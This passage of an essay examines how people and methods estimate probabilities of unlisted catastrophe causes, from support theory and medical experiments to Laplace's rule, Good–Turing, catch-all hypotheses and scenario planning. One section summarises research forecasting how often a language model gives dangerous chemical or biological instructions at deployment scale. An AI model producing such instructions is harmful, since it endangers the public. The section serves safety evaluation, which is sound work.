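Koehler and colleagues also describe how much support a residual category loses. They multiply the combined support of its parts by a weight *w* between 0 and 1. If *w* is 0.5, evidence for an unnamed cause counts half as much as it would if the question named that cause.

Suppose investigators are considering five possible causes of a factory fire, only one of which is correct. An electrical fault has a support of 20, and arson, smoking, an overheated machine and a chemical leak have 10 each. With a weight of 0.5, the theory gives the following results.

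| Question | Calculation | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|
| Was it something other than an electrical fault? | (0.5 × 40) / (20 + 0.5 × 40) | 50% |
| Was it arson, smoking, a machine or a leak? | 40 / (20 + 40) | 67% |
| Was it an electrical fault? | 20 / (20 + 0.5 × 40) | 50% |
| Was it arson? | 10 / (10 + 0.5 × 50) | 28.6% |

The first two questions cover the same four causes, but naming the causes raises their probability from 50% to 67%, assuming that it restores their full support. The last two rows show the opposite error. Asked about each cause separately, the investigators would give 50% to an electrical fault and 28.6% to each of the other four, for a total of 164%. The total exceeds 100% because the cause named in each question has its full support, while the unnamed causes have only half of theirs.

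Physicians have underestimated the probability of diagnoses missing from a list and overestimated the probability of those on it. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 junior doctors at Stanford. Half of them estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The others saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The longer list also lowered the probability given to gastroenteritis from 31% to 16%.

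In another experiment, Redelmeier and colleagues divided 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv into four groups and told them about a man who had had a heart attack. Each group estimated the probability of one outcome.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |

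Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, but the estimates add up to 164%. All four estimates were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature.

Redelmeier and colleagues accept that the physicians' estimates may have been too high partly because they took the question as a hint that the outcome it named was likely. But they point out that the Tel Aviv physicians knew colleagues were judging other outcomes. The researchers also asked medical students about the same patient. Half estimated his chance of surviving the hospital stay, and the other half estimated his chance of dying during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, for a total of 99%. If people simply overestimated whatever a question asked about, this total should have been well over 100% too.

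Later research has found these effects in other groups. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, participants' probability estimates for the possible diagnoses in three medical cases added up to more than 100%, whether they answered in words, numbers or both. The excess was larger when the list of diagnoses was longer. *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* reports that lawyers gave higher probabilities to trial outcomes that the questions described in more detail.

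### How a long list can push the total too high

Naming as many causes as possible could in principle correct for the missing ones, but the physicians' estimates suggest that it can replace one error with the other. This risk is greatest when each cause is very unlikely.

Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which people estimated how many Americans die each year from 41 causes. Botulism, a form of food poisoning, killed about 2 people a year in a population of 205 million, but participants estimated 183. They thus judged a risk of about 1 in 100 million to be about 1 in a million. They estimated 57 deaths from smallpox, when there were none. They underestimated deaths from diabetes, putting them at 1,476 when the true figure was nearly 39,000.

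Random error could explain much of this excess without support theory. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) proposes that people estimate a probability by recalling examples, and that they make random mistakes in recall. For a cause that almost never happens, these mistakes can add many examples but remove very few, so they raise estimates of very small probabilities. The excess grows with the number of causes that someone judges separately. With only two possible outcomes, the errors cancel and the estimates add up to 100% on average, as the medical students' did.

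*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* contains a related model in which people combine a limited number of imagined examples with an initial leaning towards 50%. If the true probability is *p*, the average estimate is

(*Np* + *a*) / (*N* + 2*a*),

where *N* is the number of examples and *a* is the strength of the initial leaning. Suppose *N* is 98 and *a* is 1. A pathway with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 then receives about 1%. An assessor who judges 20 such pathways separately and adds up the results gets about 20%, although the true total is 0.2% if the pathways cannot occur together. A single question covering all 20 would produce an estimate of 1.2%, which is still six times too high.

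But random error does not explain the car experiment well. The missing causes and "all other problems" together accounted for 46.8% of failures. That is close to 50%, so a pull towards the middle of the scale would have barely changed the estimate, yet the students gave 14%. It is plausible that people forget substantial causes that a list omits and also overestimate tiny causes that it includes.

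Vague evidence can push the total of people's probabilities further above 100%. Koehler and colleagues told 115 people that a student had majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, named a course the student had taken, and asked for the probability of each major. The four probabilities added up to more than 100% for all but seven participants. The total was higher when the course was typical of social scientists in general, such as statistics, than when it was an unusual choice, such as modern physics. Participants counted a course that fits all four subjects in favour of each one, although it should not raise their total.

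Someone assessing global risks could make the same mistake with news of growing international disorder. The news fits war, famine and terrorism. It may justify a higher total probability, but an assessor who considers each danger separately could count it three times.

Discussing a danger can also make it seem more likely. Slovic and colleagues describe how biologists in the 1970s drew public attention to the hypothetical risks of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. Some of the field's leaders soon regretted drawing attention to them, because the public debate came to treat imagined dangers as real. In support theory's terms, the discussion raised the support for each danger without adding evidence that it would happen.

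Listing causes can also make an outcome seem less likely when each cause is given its own small probability, which psychologists call the unlikelihood effect. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* reports a replication in which the effect was 0.70 standard deviations. It fell to 0.23 when participants saw a pie chart and disappeared when they had to solve a mathematics problem. A government report that lists 20 dangers at 1 in 10,000 each may therefore reassure its readers more than one that gives only the total of 1 in 500. Anyone who publishes such a list should state the total prominently.

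### "I cannot see how it would happen"

People often defend a very low estimate by saying they cannot see how the catastrophe would happen. Whether the estimate is more likely to be too low or too high depends on how they reached that view.

The car experiment suggests that assessors who considered the catastrophe only in general terms gave too low an estimate. Few pathways came to mind, so the catastrophe had little support. Suppose "a catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no catastrophe" has 99, which gives a judged probability of 1%. If someone then names ten pathways with a support of 0.5 each, the total support for catastrophe could rise to 5 and its judged probability to 4.8%, even if the assessor has learned no new facts.

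The rise from 1% to 4.8% does not show which estimate is better. Catastrophes can also be avoided in many ways, such as governments backing down, vaccines working and harvests recovering. Describing these in the same detail would raise the support for "no catastrophe" and lower the estimate again. For this reason, Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail.

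The possibilities a description mentions can affect decisions as well as probability estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues asked medical students whether a patient with fever and a headache needed a brain scan. The case description said many diagnoses were possible. When it mentioned only a sinus infection as an example, 20% of the students recommended a scan. When it also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% did.

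An assessor may instead have studied a long list of pathways and found each one implausible. The estimates for the listed pathways may then be too high, for the same reasons that people overestimated botulism, while the estimate for unlisted pathways may still be too low. We cannot tell from the experiments which error is larger in a particular analysis. But assigning exactly zero probability to the unlisted pathways is clearly a mistake, because failing to find another pathway does not prove that there is none.

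The strength of "I cannot see how" as evidence also depends on how likely the assessor was to find a pathway if one existed. Suppose the assessor starts with a 10% probability that a workable pathway exists. If a search would find an existing pathway nine times out of ten, an unsuccessful search should lower this probability to about 1%. If the search would find it one time in five, the probability should fall only to about 8%.

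The mechanics' answers are a reason not to trust such searches too much. They had repaired ignition faults for years, and colleagues who saw the full tree attributed about a quarter of starting failures to the ignition. Yet mechanics whose tree had no ignition branch assigned "all other problems" a smaller share than the ignition alone should have received. Failing to think of a cause, even a familiar one, is weak evidence against it unless the person has searched systematically.

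The claim "I can easily see how it would happen" deserves the same scrutiny. A vivid story can make an event seem more likely without making it so, and ten such stories can push the total probability estimate far too high. Scenario exercises can have this effect too.

### Numbers for causes nobody has thought of

In 2024 the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that various kinds of disaster would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years, and it included a residual category called "the unexpected". It gave war 23%, a natural pandemic 22%, the unexpected 21%, AI 10% and an asteroid impact 0.02%.

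Four forecasters gave estimates of 30%, 20%, 20% and 15% for "the unexpected". Samotsvety combined them by converting each probability to odds and taking the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four odds. The estimates for all the categories did not have to add up to 100%, so giving more probability to the named categories did not force the forecasters to give less to the unexpected, as may have happened in the car experiment. One event could also count in several categories, so it is wrong to add the percentages.

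The forecasters' comments show that they had little basis for the 21%. One first thought that some unlisted cause was extremely likely to kill a million people in a year, but then noticed that the causes of death on that scale were essentially the World Health Organization's top ten, all diseases. This forecaster settled on a lower figure, partly by comparing it with the sum of the other estimates. Another wrote, "Probably not thinking of some stuff". A third worried because probability theory works badly when the right category is missing from the list.

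Much of the 21% may also concern disasters that people can easily imagine. The category covers everything absent from Samotsvety's main list, including several items, such as famine, that the forecasters considered but did not estimate separately. Famines that killed more than a million people in a year struck the Soviet Union in 1932–33, Bengal in 1943 and China in 1959–61. Three such famines in a century imply about a 26% chance of at least one per decade. Large famines have become rarer since then, but the historical rate shows that causes the forecasters had not considered need not account for much of the 21%.

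The 21% figure also doesn't translate directly into a chance of global catastrophe, which requires about 800 times as many deaths. The conversion depends on α, which sets how quickly probabilities shrink as death tolls rise in Taleb and colleagues' fat-tailed distributions. A 21% chance of a million deaths implies about a 1 in 135 chance of 800 million deaths if α is 0.5, but about 1 in 108,000 if α is 1.5. We can't tell from Samotsvety's estimate which value to use, and a new kind of disaster might not follow such a distribution.

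Toby Ord considers much worse outcomes in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He puts the chance that unforeseen human-made risks will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects within a century at about 1 in 30. Unlike Samotsvety, he gives a separate estimate of about 1 in 50 for other human-made risks that people have already identified, so the 1 in 30 is closer to an estimate for unlisted pathways. It is a substantial part of the total risk from all causes, which he puts at about 1 in 6.

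Ord's figure of 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks is a judgement, not a calculation from data. He intends his figures to be of the right order of magnitude and says any of them could easily be three times too high or too low, which here gives a range from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. He argues mainly from history. If scientists in 1930 had listed the threats to humanity's survival over the next hundred years, they would have missed most of the human-made ones that now worry him, including nuclear weapons.

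This is good evidence that lists of human-made dangers become outdated, and a reason not to treat today's list as complete. It is much weaker evidence for 1 in 30, because none of the dangers the scientists would have missed has yet destroyed humanity. The argument also requires an estimate of how likely a newly discovered danger is to cause the disaster, and history does not provide one. By the 3/*n* rule, 96 years without such a disaster support an upper limit of about 3% a year. Ord's 1 in 30 amounts to about 0.03% a year, so the record since 1930 is equally compatible with a risk ten times higher or thousands of times lower.

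## What probability theory says about possibilities not yet seen or conceived

Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks was a judgement. Statisticians and philosophers have looked for a firmer basis for such estimates, and have worked on two separate problems. The first concerns kinds of event that nobody has observed yet, such as beetle species missing from a museum's collection, and statisticians have formulas for it. The second concerns hypotheses that nobody has conceived, such as the theory of relativity in 1850, and there is mainly a debate about whether any formula could work.

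### Laplace's rule of succession

In the eighteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely an event is on the next occasion if it has happened *s* times in *n* trials. He assumed that every trial has the same unknown probability *p* and that, before the first trial, all values of *p* between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After the trials, the weight on each value of *p* is proportional to *p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˢ. The average of *p* under these weights is

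(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

For an event that has never happened in *n* trials, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) on the next trial. The estimate shrinks as the record grows but never reaches zero. The 3/*n* rule uses the same kind of record to give an upper limit instead of a single estimate.

Laplace's rule doesn't require a list of causes, so an assessor can apply it directly to a global catastrophe. Under the same assumptions, the chance of at least one event in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). The table sets *m* to 74, for the years 2027 to 2100. Its last row assumes that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death killed too slowly to count.

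| Period without a catastrophe | Years | Chance next year | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 1945 | 81 | 1 in 83 | 47% |
| Since 1500 | 526 | 1 in 528 | 12% |
| Last 10,000 years | 10,000 | 1 in 10,002 | 0.7% |

The correct row depends on whether the risk has stayed the same. Anyone who thinks nuclear weapons changed it has to use the short record, which gives 47%.

Most of the 47% figure comes from Laplace's starting assumption, so the calculation is not a good reason to believe it. If all values of *p* are equally likely, the chance of a catastrophe in the first year is 50% before any evidence, and 81 quiet years lower the chance for the next year only to 1 in 83. A more general version of the rule replaces 1/(*n* + 2) with *a*/(*n* + *a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* describe the starting belief and Laplace's choice is *a* = *b* = 1. With *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 1, the same 81 years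 give about 1 in 8,200 for next year and 0.6% by 2100. A short record is compatible with both answers, so a very low probability calculated from it mainly reflects what the assessor believed at the start.

### The share of accidents that will be of a new kind

Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, traces another method to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good. It estimates how much of a population a sample has missed. Cohen and Sackrowitz (1990), in *Admissibility of Estimators of the Probability of Unobserved Outcomes*, give the formula: the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is about

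*n*₁ / *N*,

where *n*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *N* is the number of observations.

The reason is that the next observation is in nearly the same position as one left out of the sample. The kind of an observation left out would be new to the rest only if it occurred once in the whole sample. If we leave out each observation in turn, the share that would have been new is therefore exactly *n*₁/*N*.

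Suppose a regulator has a catalogue of 500 accidents at chemical plants, sorted by cause. Twenty common causes account for 460 of them, and each of the other 40 accidents has a cause that appears only once. The estimated share of future accidents with causes missing from the catalogue is therefore 40/500, or about 8%. If the plants have 50 accidents a year, the regulator should expect about four such accidents next year but can't describe them in advance.

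The estimate of the share of a population that a sample has missed varies a good deal from sample to sample. *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* describes five computer-generated samples, each of 100 observations from a population with 1,000 equally common kinds. Each sample missed between 90% and 91% of the population, but the estimates ranged from 84% to 96%. The total number of kinds calculated from these estimates ranged from 575 to 2,450.

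The regulator's 8% is a share of accidents, not the chance of a disaster. To get that chance, the regulator would have to multiply the four new-kind accidents expected each year by the fraction of such accidents that would be disastrous. The chance is about 0.4% a year if that fraction is 1 in 1,000, and about 1 in 2.5 million a year if it is 1 in 10 million. The formula can't be used to determine the fraction, because it is based on counts of the kinds of accident and not on the damage they do.

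The estimate also depends on how finely the regulator sorts the accidents. If the catalogue recorded the make of every valve and the weather on the day, every accident would be unique and the estimate would be 100%. If it listed only two causes, "human error" and "equipment failure", the estimate would be zero. A low estimate may therefore mean only that the categories are broad.

Finally, the method assumes that the observations are independent and come from a stable source. If the plants switch to a new chemical process, the old catalogue is a poor guide to the next accident. For global catastrophes, the formula would give 0/0 because the catalogue would have no entries. Records of smaller disasters could support an estimate of how often a disaster has a new cause. That estimate would justify a residual category for unlisted causes, but it would not show how likely those causes are to kill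 a tenth of humanity.

### Extrapolating from extreme values

Extreme value theory, which Taleb and colleagues prefer to forecasting tournaments, models the sizes of events instead of their kinds. Its central theorem says that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest of many independent values from the same distribution approaches one of three standard shapes as the number of values grows. The shapes differ in their tails. In the Gumbel shape, the chance of exceeding a level falls exponentially as the level rises. In the Fréchet shape, it falls more slowly, as a power of the level. The Weibull shape has a ceiling that no value can exceed.

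An engineer with a century of tide measurements can fit one of these shapes and estimate the height that the sea has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching in any given year. The record doesn't have to include a tide that high, and the engineer doesn't have to list the storms that could cause one. But the method needs many comparable measurements, a process that doesn't change, and data that reach far enough into the tail for the theorem to apply. Extrapolating from 100 years of data to a 10,000-year event is also hard to check, because the check would take far longer than anyone can wait.

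*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting where extrapolations on that scale can be checked. A company may test an AI language model on a thousand queries before releasing it to users who send billions. The company can specify an outcome exactly, such as the model giving instructions for making chlorine gas, but it can't list all the queries that might lead to that outcome. The same problem arises with a catastrophe whose possible causes can't all be listed.

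The usual test records only whether each query produced the behaviour. Jones and colleagues instead measured each query's probability of producing it. Many queries that the model nearly always refuses still have a small chance of producing the behaviour. The researchers converted each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of queries.

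Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries succeeds with probability 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The straight line implies that it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.7 at 10,000 and 1.8 at 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 queries should then succeed about 1.7% of the time.

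The researchers tried this on 2024 versions of Anthropic's Claude, with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The predictions were too low 34% of the time. An alternative method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ten, gave predictions that were too low 72% of the time.

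The difference was larger for predictions of what fraction of queries would exceed a danger threshold that no test query had reached. Extreme value theory was typically off by a factor of 6 or 7 and the bell curve by a factor of between 2,000 and 11,000, so a model that describes ordinary cases well can be badly wrong about rare ones.

This is good evidence that data can support a small probability for an outcome even when nobody can list its causes. The evidence applies to queries like those in the test and to deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues did not study users who adapt their queries to the model, and someone had to name the behaviour before its probability could be estimated.

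The method also depends on knowing how close each query came to producing the behaviour. To use it for a global catastrophe, an assessor would need to know how close humanity came to losing a tenth of its population in each of many comparable years. A few near misses are famous, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, but they differ from one another and nobody can measure how likely each was to end in disaster.

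### What humanity's survival shows

The record for natural dangers is much longer. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) infer a limit on the yearly risk of extinction from the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. If extinction has a constant rate μ per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). They rule out rates that would have made 200,000 years of survival very unlikely. The table gives the highest yearly risk not ruled out under a moderate and a very strict standard for "very unlikely".

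| Record of survival | Survival had a 1 in 10 chance | Survival had a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (older fossils) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 is about 1 in 870 per century. These limits cover all natural causes together, including undiscovered ones, because those could also have ended the species during the past 200,000 years.

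But one reason to distrust any such record is that nobody would be here to study it if humanity had died out. Anyone who examines humanity's past will find that humanity survived, whatever the odds were, just as someone who interviews only the veterans of a war will find that all of them survived it, however dangerous it was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this bias matters. They assumed that early humans had to take some further step, such as developing language or science, before anyone could study fossils, and recalculated the limits given that humanity took this step before dying out. In their first model, the step has the same chance of happening every year. Even if the step would normally take far longer than 200,000 years, the moderate limit rises only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

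The bias is small because a high extinction rate would mostly leave survivors with short histories. If species like ours typically lasted 1,000 years, the few that developed science would mostly have done so unusually early. Their scientists would look back on about 1,000 years of history, not 200,000.

The bias is larger if it is nearly impossible for science to develop early. Suppose science always takes exactly 200,000 years to develop. Any species that studies its own past would then find that it had survived at least that long, however high the risk, so the length of its survival would not be evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider it implausible that an early start is so unlikely. If the yearly risk had been 1 in 10,000, humanity would have had less than a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting 200,000 years, and they see no reason to think that an early start was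 even less likely than that. They also point out that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

The extinction rates of other species provide a check, since our existence depends much less on whether those species survived. The highest estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is a median of 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, well below both limits from the 200,000-year record.

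This is a strong case for a very low probability of natural extinction. It does not cover a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because the species could have recovered from many such losses in 200,000 years. It also does not cover dangers that are new or have grown. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recall that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If only 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars would end humanity, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their strictest limit.

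### The catch-all hypothesis

A pathway that a recent technology has opened leaves no long record, so an assessor might treat it as a hypothesis and apply Bayes's theorem. The theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* after evidence *E* as

*P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *H*) × *P*(*H*) / *P*(*E*).

Here *P*(*E* | *H*) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if *H* is true. To calculate *P*(*E*), the assessor has to multiply the likelihood of every possible hypothesis by its prior probability (its probability before the evidence) and add the results. That requires a complete list of hypotheses. In a 1962 discussion reprinted as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), the statistician George Barnard objected that nobody can ever write such a list.

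One remedy is to complete the list with a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above". Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, name the philosopher Abner Shimony as an early advocate of the idea, in 1970. The catch-all needs a prior probability, which an assessor can at least guess, and a likelihood, which is much harder to supply. The catch-all's likelihood is the average of the likelihoods of the hypotheses it covers, weighted by their probabilities, and nobody can calculate that average without knowing what the hypotheses are.

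Suppose a doctor gives a patient a 50% chance of having disease A, 45% of having disease B and 5% of having something else. A blood test then gives a result that occurs in 1% of people with A and 0.1% of people with B. The probability that the patient has something else now depends on how often other diseases produce that result.

| Assumed likelihood under "something else" | Probability of "something else" after the test |
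|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 100% | 90% |

The doctor can still conclude that A is about 11 times as likely as B, because the catch-all cancels out of that comparison. But the evidence doesn't determine the probability of A itself, or of "something else". That can change, and a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease. The disease moves out of the catch-all and becomes a separate hypothesis, and doctors can then find out how often it causes the symptoms.

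The missing likelihood also weakens the argument that a catastrophe is improbable because none has happened so far. If a known pathway has existed for 80 years and had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of 80 years without one was only 45%, so the lack of a catastrophe is some evidence against a risk that high. If an unlisted pathway opened last year, a year without a catastrophe was almost certain whether or not the pathway is dangerous, so the record barely lowers the probability that it is.

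Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all makes sense as something a person can believe in. They argue that to understand "all other possibilities", a person would have to grasp the complete set of possibilities, including those that nobody can describe. But they concede that people can have degrees of belief in things they cannot spell out precisely.

Their objection is stronger against a catch-all for scientific theories than against a residual category for the causes of a catastrophe. "A tenth of humanity dies within five years from a cause not on this list" has a clear meaning, and investigators could check afterwards whether it had happened. It is therefore legitimate to assign the residual category a probability, but Bayes's theorem does not supply one because the catch-all lacks a likelihood.

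### Unconceived alternatives

History might show how often the right hypothesis is missing. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than every rival they can think of, which works only if the true theory is among the candidates. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in the 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* that the true theory was often missing. Later scientists repeatedly accepted theories that nobody had conceived earlier, even though the earlier evidence would have supported them about as well as the ones accepted then.

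Stanford's main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each defended a mechanism without conceiving of alternatives that biologists later took seriously. Similarly, nineteenth-century physicists had never considered special relativity, let alone rejected it, as Steele and Stefánsson note. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives to their own fundamental theories.

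Some critics reply that there are now far more scientists, with better instruments, so they search the possibilities more thoroughly than Darwin could. Stanford answers that peer review and research funding now favour cautious projects, which may discourage scientists from looking for radical alternatives. It is hard to say which effect is stronger.

Another reply is that a new theory often keeps most of what was useful in the old one. Engineers still design bridges with Newton's mechanics, so earlier engineers made no important mistakes about bridges by not knowing about relativity. An unconceived theory can make a low estimate of risk wrong only if it changes the probability of the outcome. Some theories do, as when the physics of the early twentieth century led to nuclear weapons.

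Stanford's cases, like Ord's thought experiment about scientists in 1930, are a reason to give the residual category a probability above zero, but they do not show how far above. To work out how often scientists overlook the right hypothesis, someone would have to count the times they considered it as well as the times they didn't.

### Revising probabilities when a new possibility appears

Someone who gives an event zero probability can never raise that probability by Bayes's theorem, since zero times any likelihood is still zero. Yet people do come to believe in dangers they had never thought of. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) proposed that when people become aware of a new possibility, they should shift probability to it from all the old ones while keeping the ratios between the old probabilities the same.

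A clear case of an unlisted pathway comes from Panama, where French doctors put the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease, but did not know that the bowls could help spread it.

In Karni and Vierø's theory, a "state" specifies the result that each available action would have. With two actions (bowls or no bowls) and two results (fever or no fever), there are four states. Suppose the doctors had put a patient's chance of catching the fever at 25%, with or without the bowls. The table shows two ways to revise the probabilities after the discovery.

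| State | Before | Revision 1 | Revision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever with or without bowls | 25% | 24% | 15% |
| No fever with or without bowls | 75% | 72% | 45% |
| Fever only with bowls | 0 | 4% | 40% |
| Fever only without bowls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Chance of fever if the doctors use bowls** | **25%** | **28%** | **55%** |

Both revisions obey the rule, because the second state remains three times as likely as the first. The rule does not determine whether the new state should have a probability of 4% or 40%. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this and reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine anyone's prior probabilities either. The comparison is fair, but someone who needs a probability for a newly discovered danger must still get it from another source.

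Steele and Stefánsson argue that even the ratios between the probabilities of the original possibilities need not stay the same when you become aware of a new one. In one of their examples, your partner claims to be working late, but you see them enter your best friend's house and conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party, which had not occurred to you. You should now think an affair less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, although both possibilities were on your original list.

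The same can happen with catastrophes. Suppose an assessor in 1980 thought that a nuclear war and a pandemic were equally likely to kill a tenth of humanity. If the assessor then learned that smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests, they should raise the figure for nuclear war relative to that for a pandemic. Discovering a new pathway can change the probabilities of entries already on a list, as well as add a new entry.

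Defenders of the rule can split the change into two steps. A person first makes room for the new possibility while keeping the old ratios, then learns something from it and changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reject this because nothing happens between the two steps that could explain the second. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) also separates two stages, in response to similar counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. But Roussos argues that philosophers need a theory of how awareness itself changes before they can say which beliefs should stay fixed. In practice, the dispute means that a risk assessor who learns of a new pathway should review the whole list, not just scale down the old figures.

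People can also expect to discover something new without knowing what it will be. Karni and Vierø (2016) developed a theory in which a person's choices reveal how likely they think such a discovery is. That belief may not match how often discoveries occur. Steele and Stefánsson describe a model by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin that comes closer to using data. In it, the probability of the catch-all depends on how often the person has overlooked possibilities in the past. An organisation could record its own surprises in the same way. Like the Good–Turing estimate, this record would help it estimate how often to expect something new, but not how often the new thing would be a catastrophe.

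### Giving a range instead of one number

An assessor who cannot justify a single probability for unlisted pathways can give a range. Karni and Vierø describe a theory by the economist Asen Kochov in which people who know they may be overlooking possibilities hold a set of probabilities and revise it as they come to understand their situation better. In *New theory about old evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015) use sets of probabilities for the catch-all hypothesis. When a new theory is proposed, they divide the old catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all.

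A range of probabilities avoids false precision, but it is useful only if there are reasons for its upper and lower limits. If an assessor gives a dangerous pathway a 0 to 10% probability of existing, and a search that would find it nine times out of ten finds nothing, the range narrows to between 0 and about 1.1%. A completely open-minded assessor, who starts with a range from 0 to 100%, would learn nothing because the range would stay the same. Its upper limit represents certainty that the pathway exists, and a failed search that could have missed the pathway does not change that certainty.

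A range of probabilities can also leave a decision open. If a protective measure is worth its cost whenever the risk exceeds 1 in 1,000, a range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 does not settle whether to adopt it. A government that acts on the upper end may be relying on the least well supported part of the estimate, while one that acts on the lower end would ignore any danger for which the evidence is thin.

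The record of survival supports an upper bound of roughly 1 in 870 per century on the risk of natural extinction, and the lower bound can be very close to zero. For a catastrophe from new technology, none of these methods gives an upper bound nearly that low. They don't give a high lower bound either, so an assessor needs further evidence to insist either that the risk is at least 10% or that it is below 1 in 10,000.

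## What scenario planning does to probability judgements

Organisations that cannot calculate the probability of an unfamiliar danger often write scenarios instead, each describing one possible future and how it might come about. In scenario planning, a group writes several sharply different scenarios and asks how its plans would fare in each. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, trace the method to government agencies in the United States and France in the 1950s. By 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies reported using it.

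The founders of scenario planning did not intend it to produce probabilities. But people who spend a day discussing a possible future may afterwards think it more likely, or feel more certain of their forecasts.

### Shell and the three miracles

The best-known early user of scenario planning was the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, where the economist Pierre Wack directed the work from 1971 to 1981. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argues that forecasts usually assume the future will resemble the present, so they are often right but fail when a major change arrives and a company needs them most. Wack wanted scenarios to change how managers thought the world worked, not to give them a better forecast.

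In September 1972 Wack's team presented two families of scenarios to Shell's top management. In one, the oil-producing countries held back production, and prices rose steeply by the end of 1975. In the other, enough oil somehow remained available. The team included the second family to show managers what they would have to believe in order to carry on as usual.

One of those reassuring scenarios required three "miracles". Explorers had to find large new reserves in every oil province at once, the producing countries had to pump oil as fast as consumers wanted it, and there could be no war, accident or surge in demand, because there would be no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each province a 30% chance of yielding the necessary reserves, but thought success in all of them very unlikely. With five independent provinces, for example, the chance would be 0.3⁵, about 1 in 400.

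The oil crisis came in October 1973, about two years earlier than in the scenarios. Wack admits that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres had been acting on the 1972 scenarios. The episode is a single success, described by the person in charge, so it is weak evidence that the method works in general. Wack's team did judge likelihoods, though mostly without numbers. It considered the first family of scenarios the most likely and later dropped the second as implausible.

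The decision researcher Paul Schoemaker brought the method to a wider business audience. His 1995 article *Scenario Planning*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, recommends it as a remedy for overconfidence and tunnel vision. He argues that managers who imagine a wider range of futures are better placed to take advantage of unexpected opportunities.

### The usual steps

*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes eight steps in Intuitive Logics, a popular version of scenario planning. A group studying the British housing market might apply them as follows.

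1. Choose the issue, here the housing market.
2. List the forces that could affect it, such as interest rates, wages and planning rules.
3. Link related forces in diagrams of cause and effect, each leading to an outcome such as the median house price.
4. For each diagram, describe the two most extreme outcomes that still seem plausible.
5. Rank the diagrams by how uncertain their outcomes are and how much they matter, and keep the top two.
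6. Combine the two extreme outcomes of one diagram with the two of the other, which gives a grid of four futures.
7. Add details of what the world would be like in each.
8. Write a story explaining how each future comes about.

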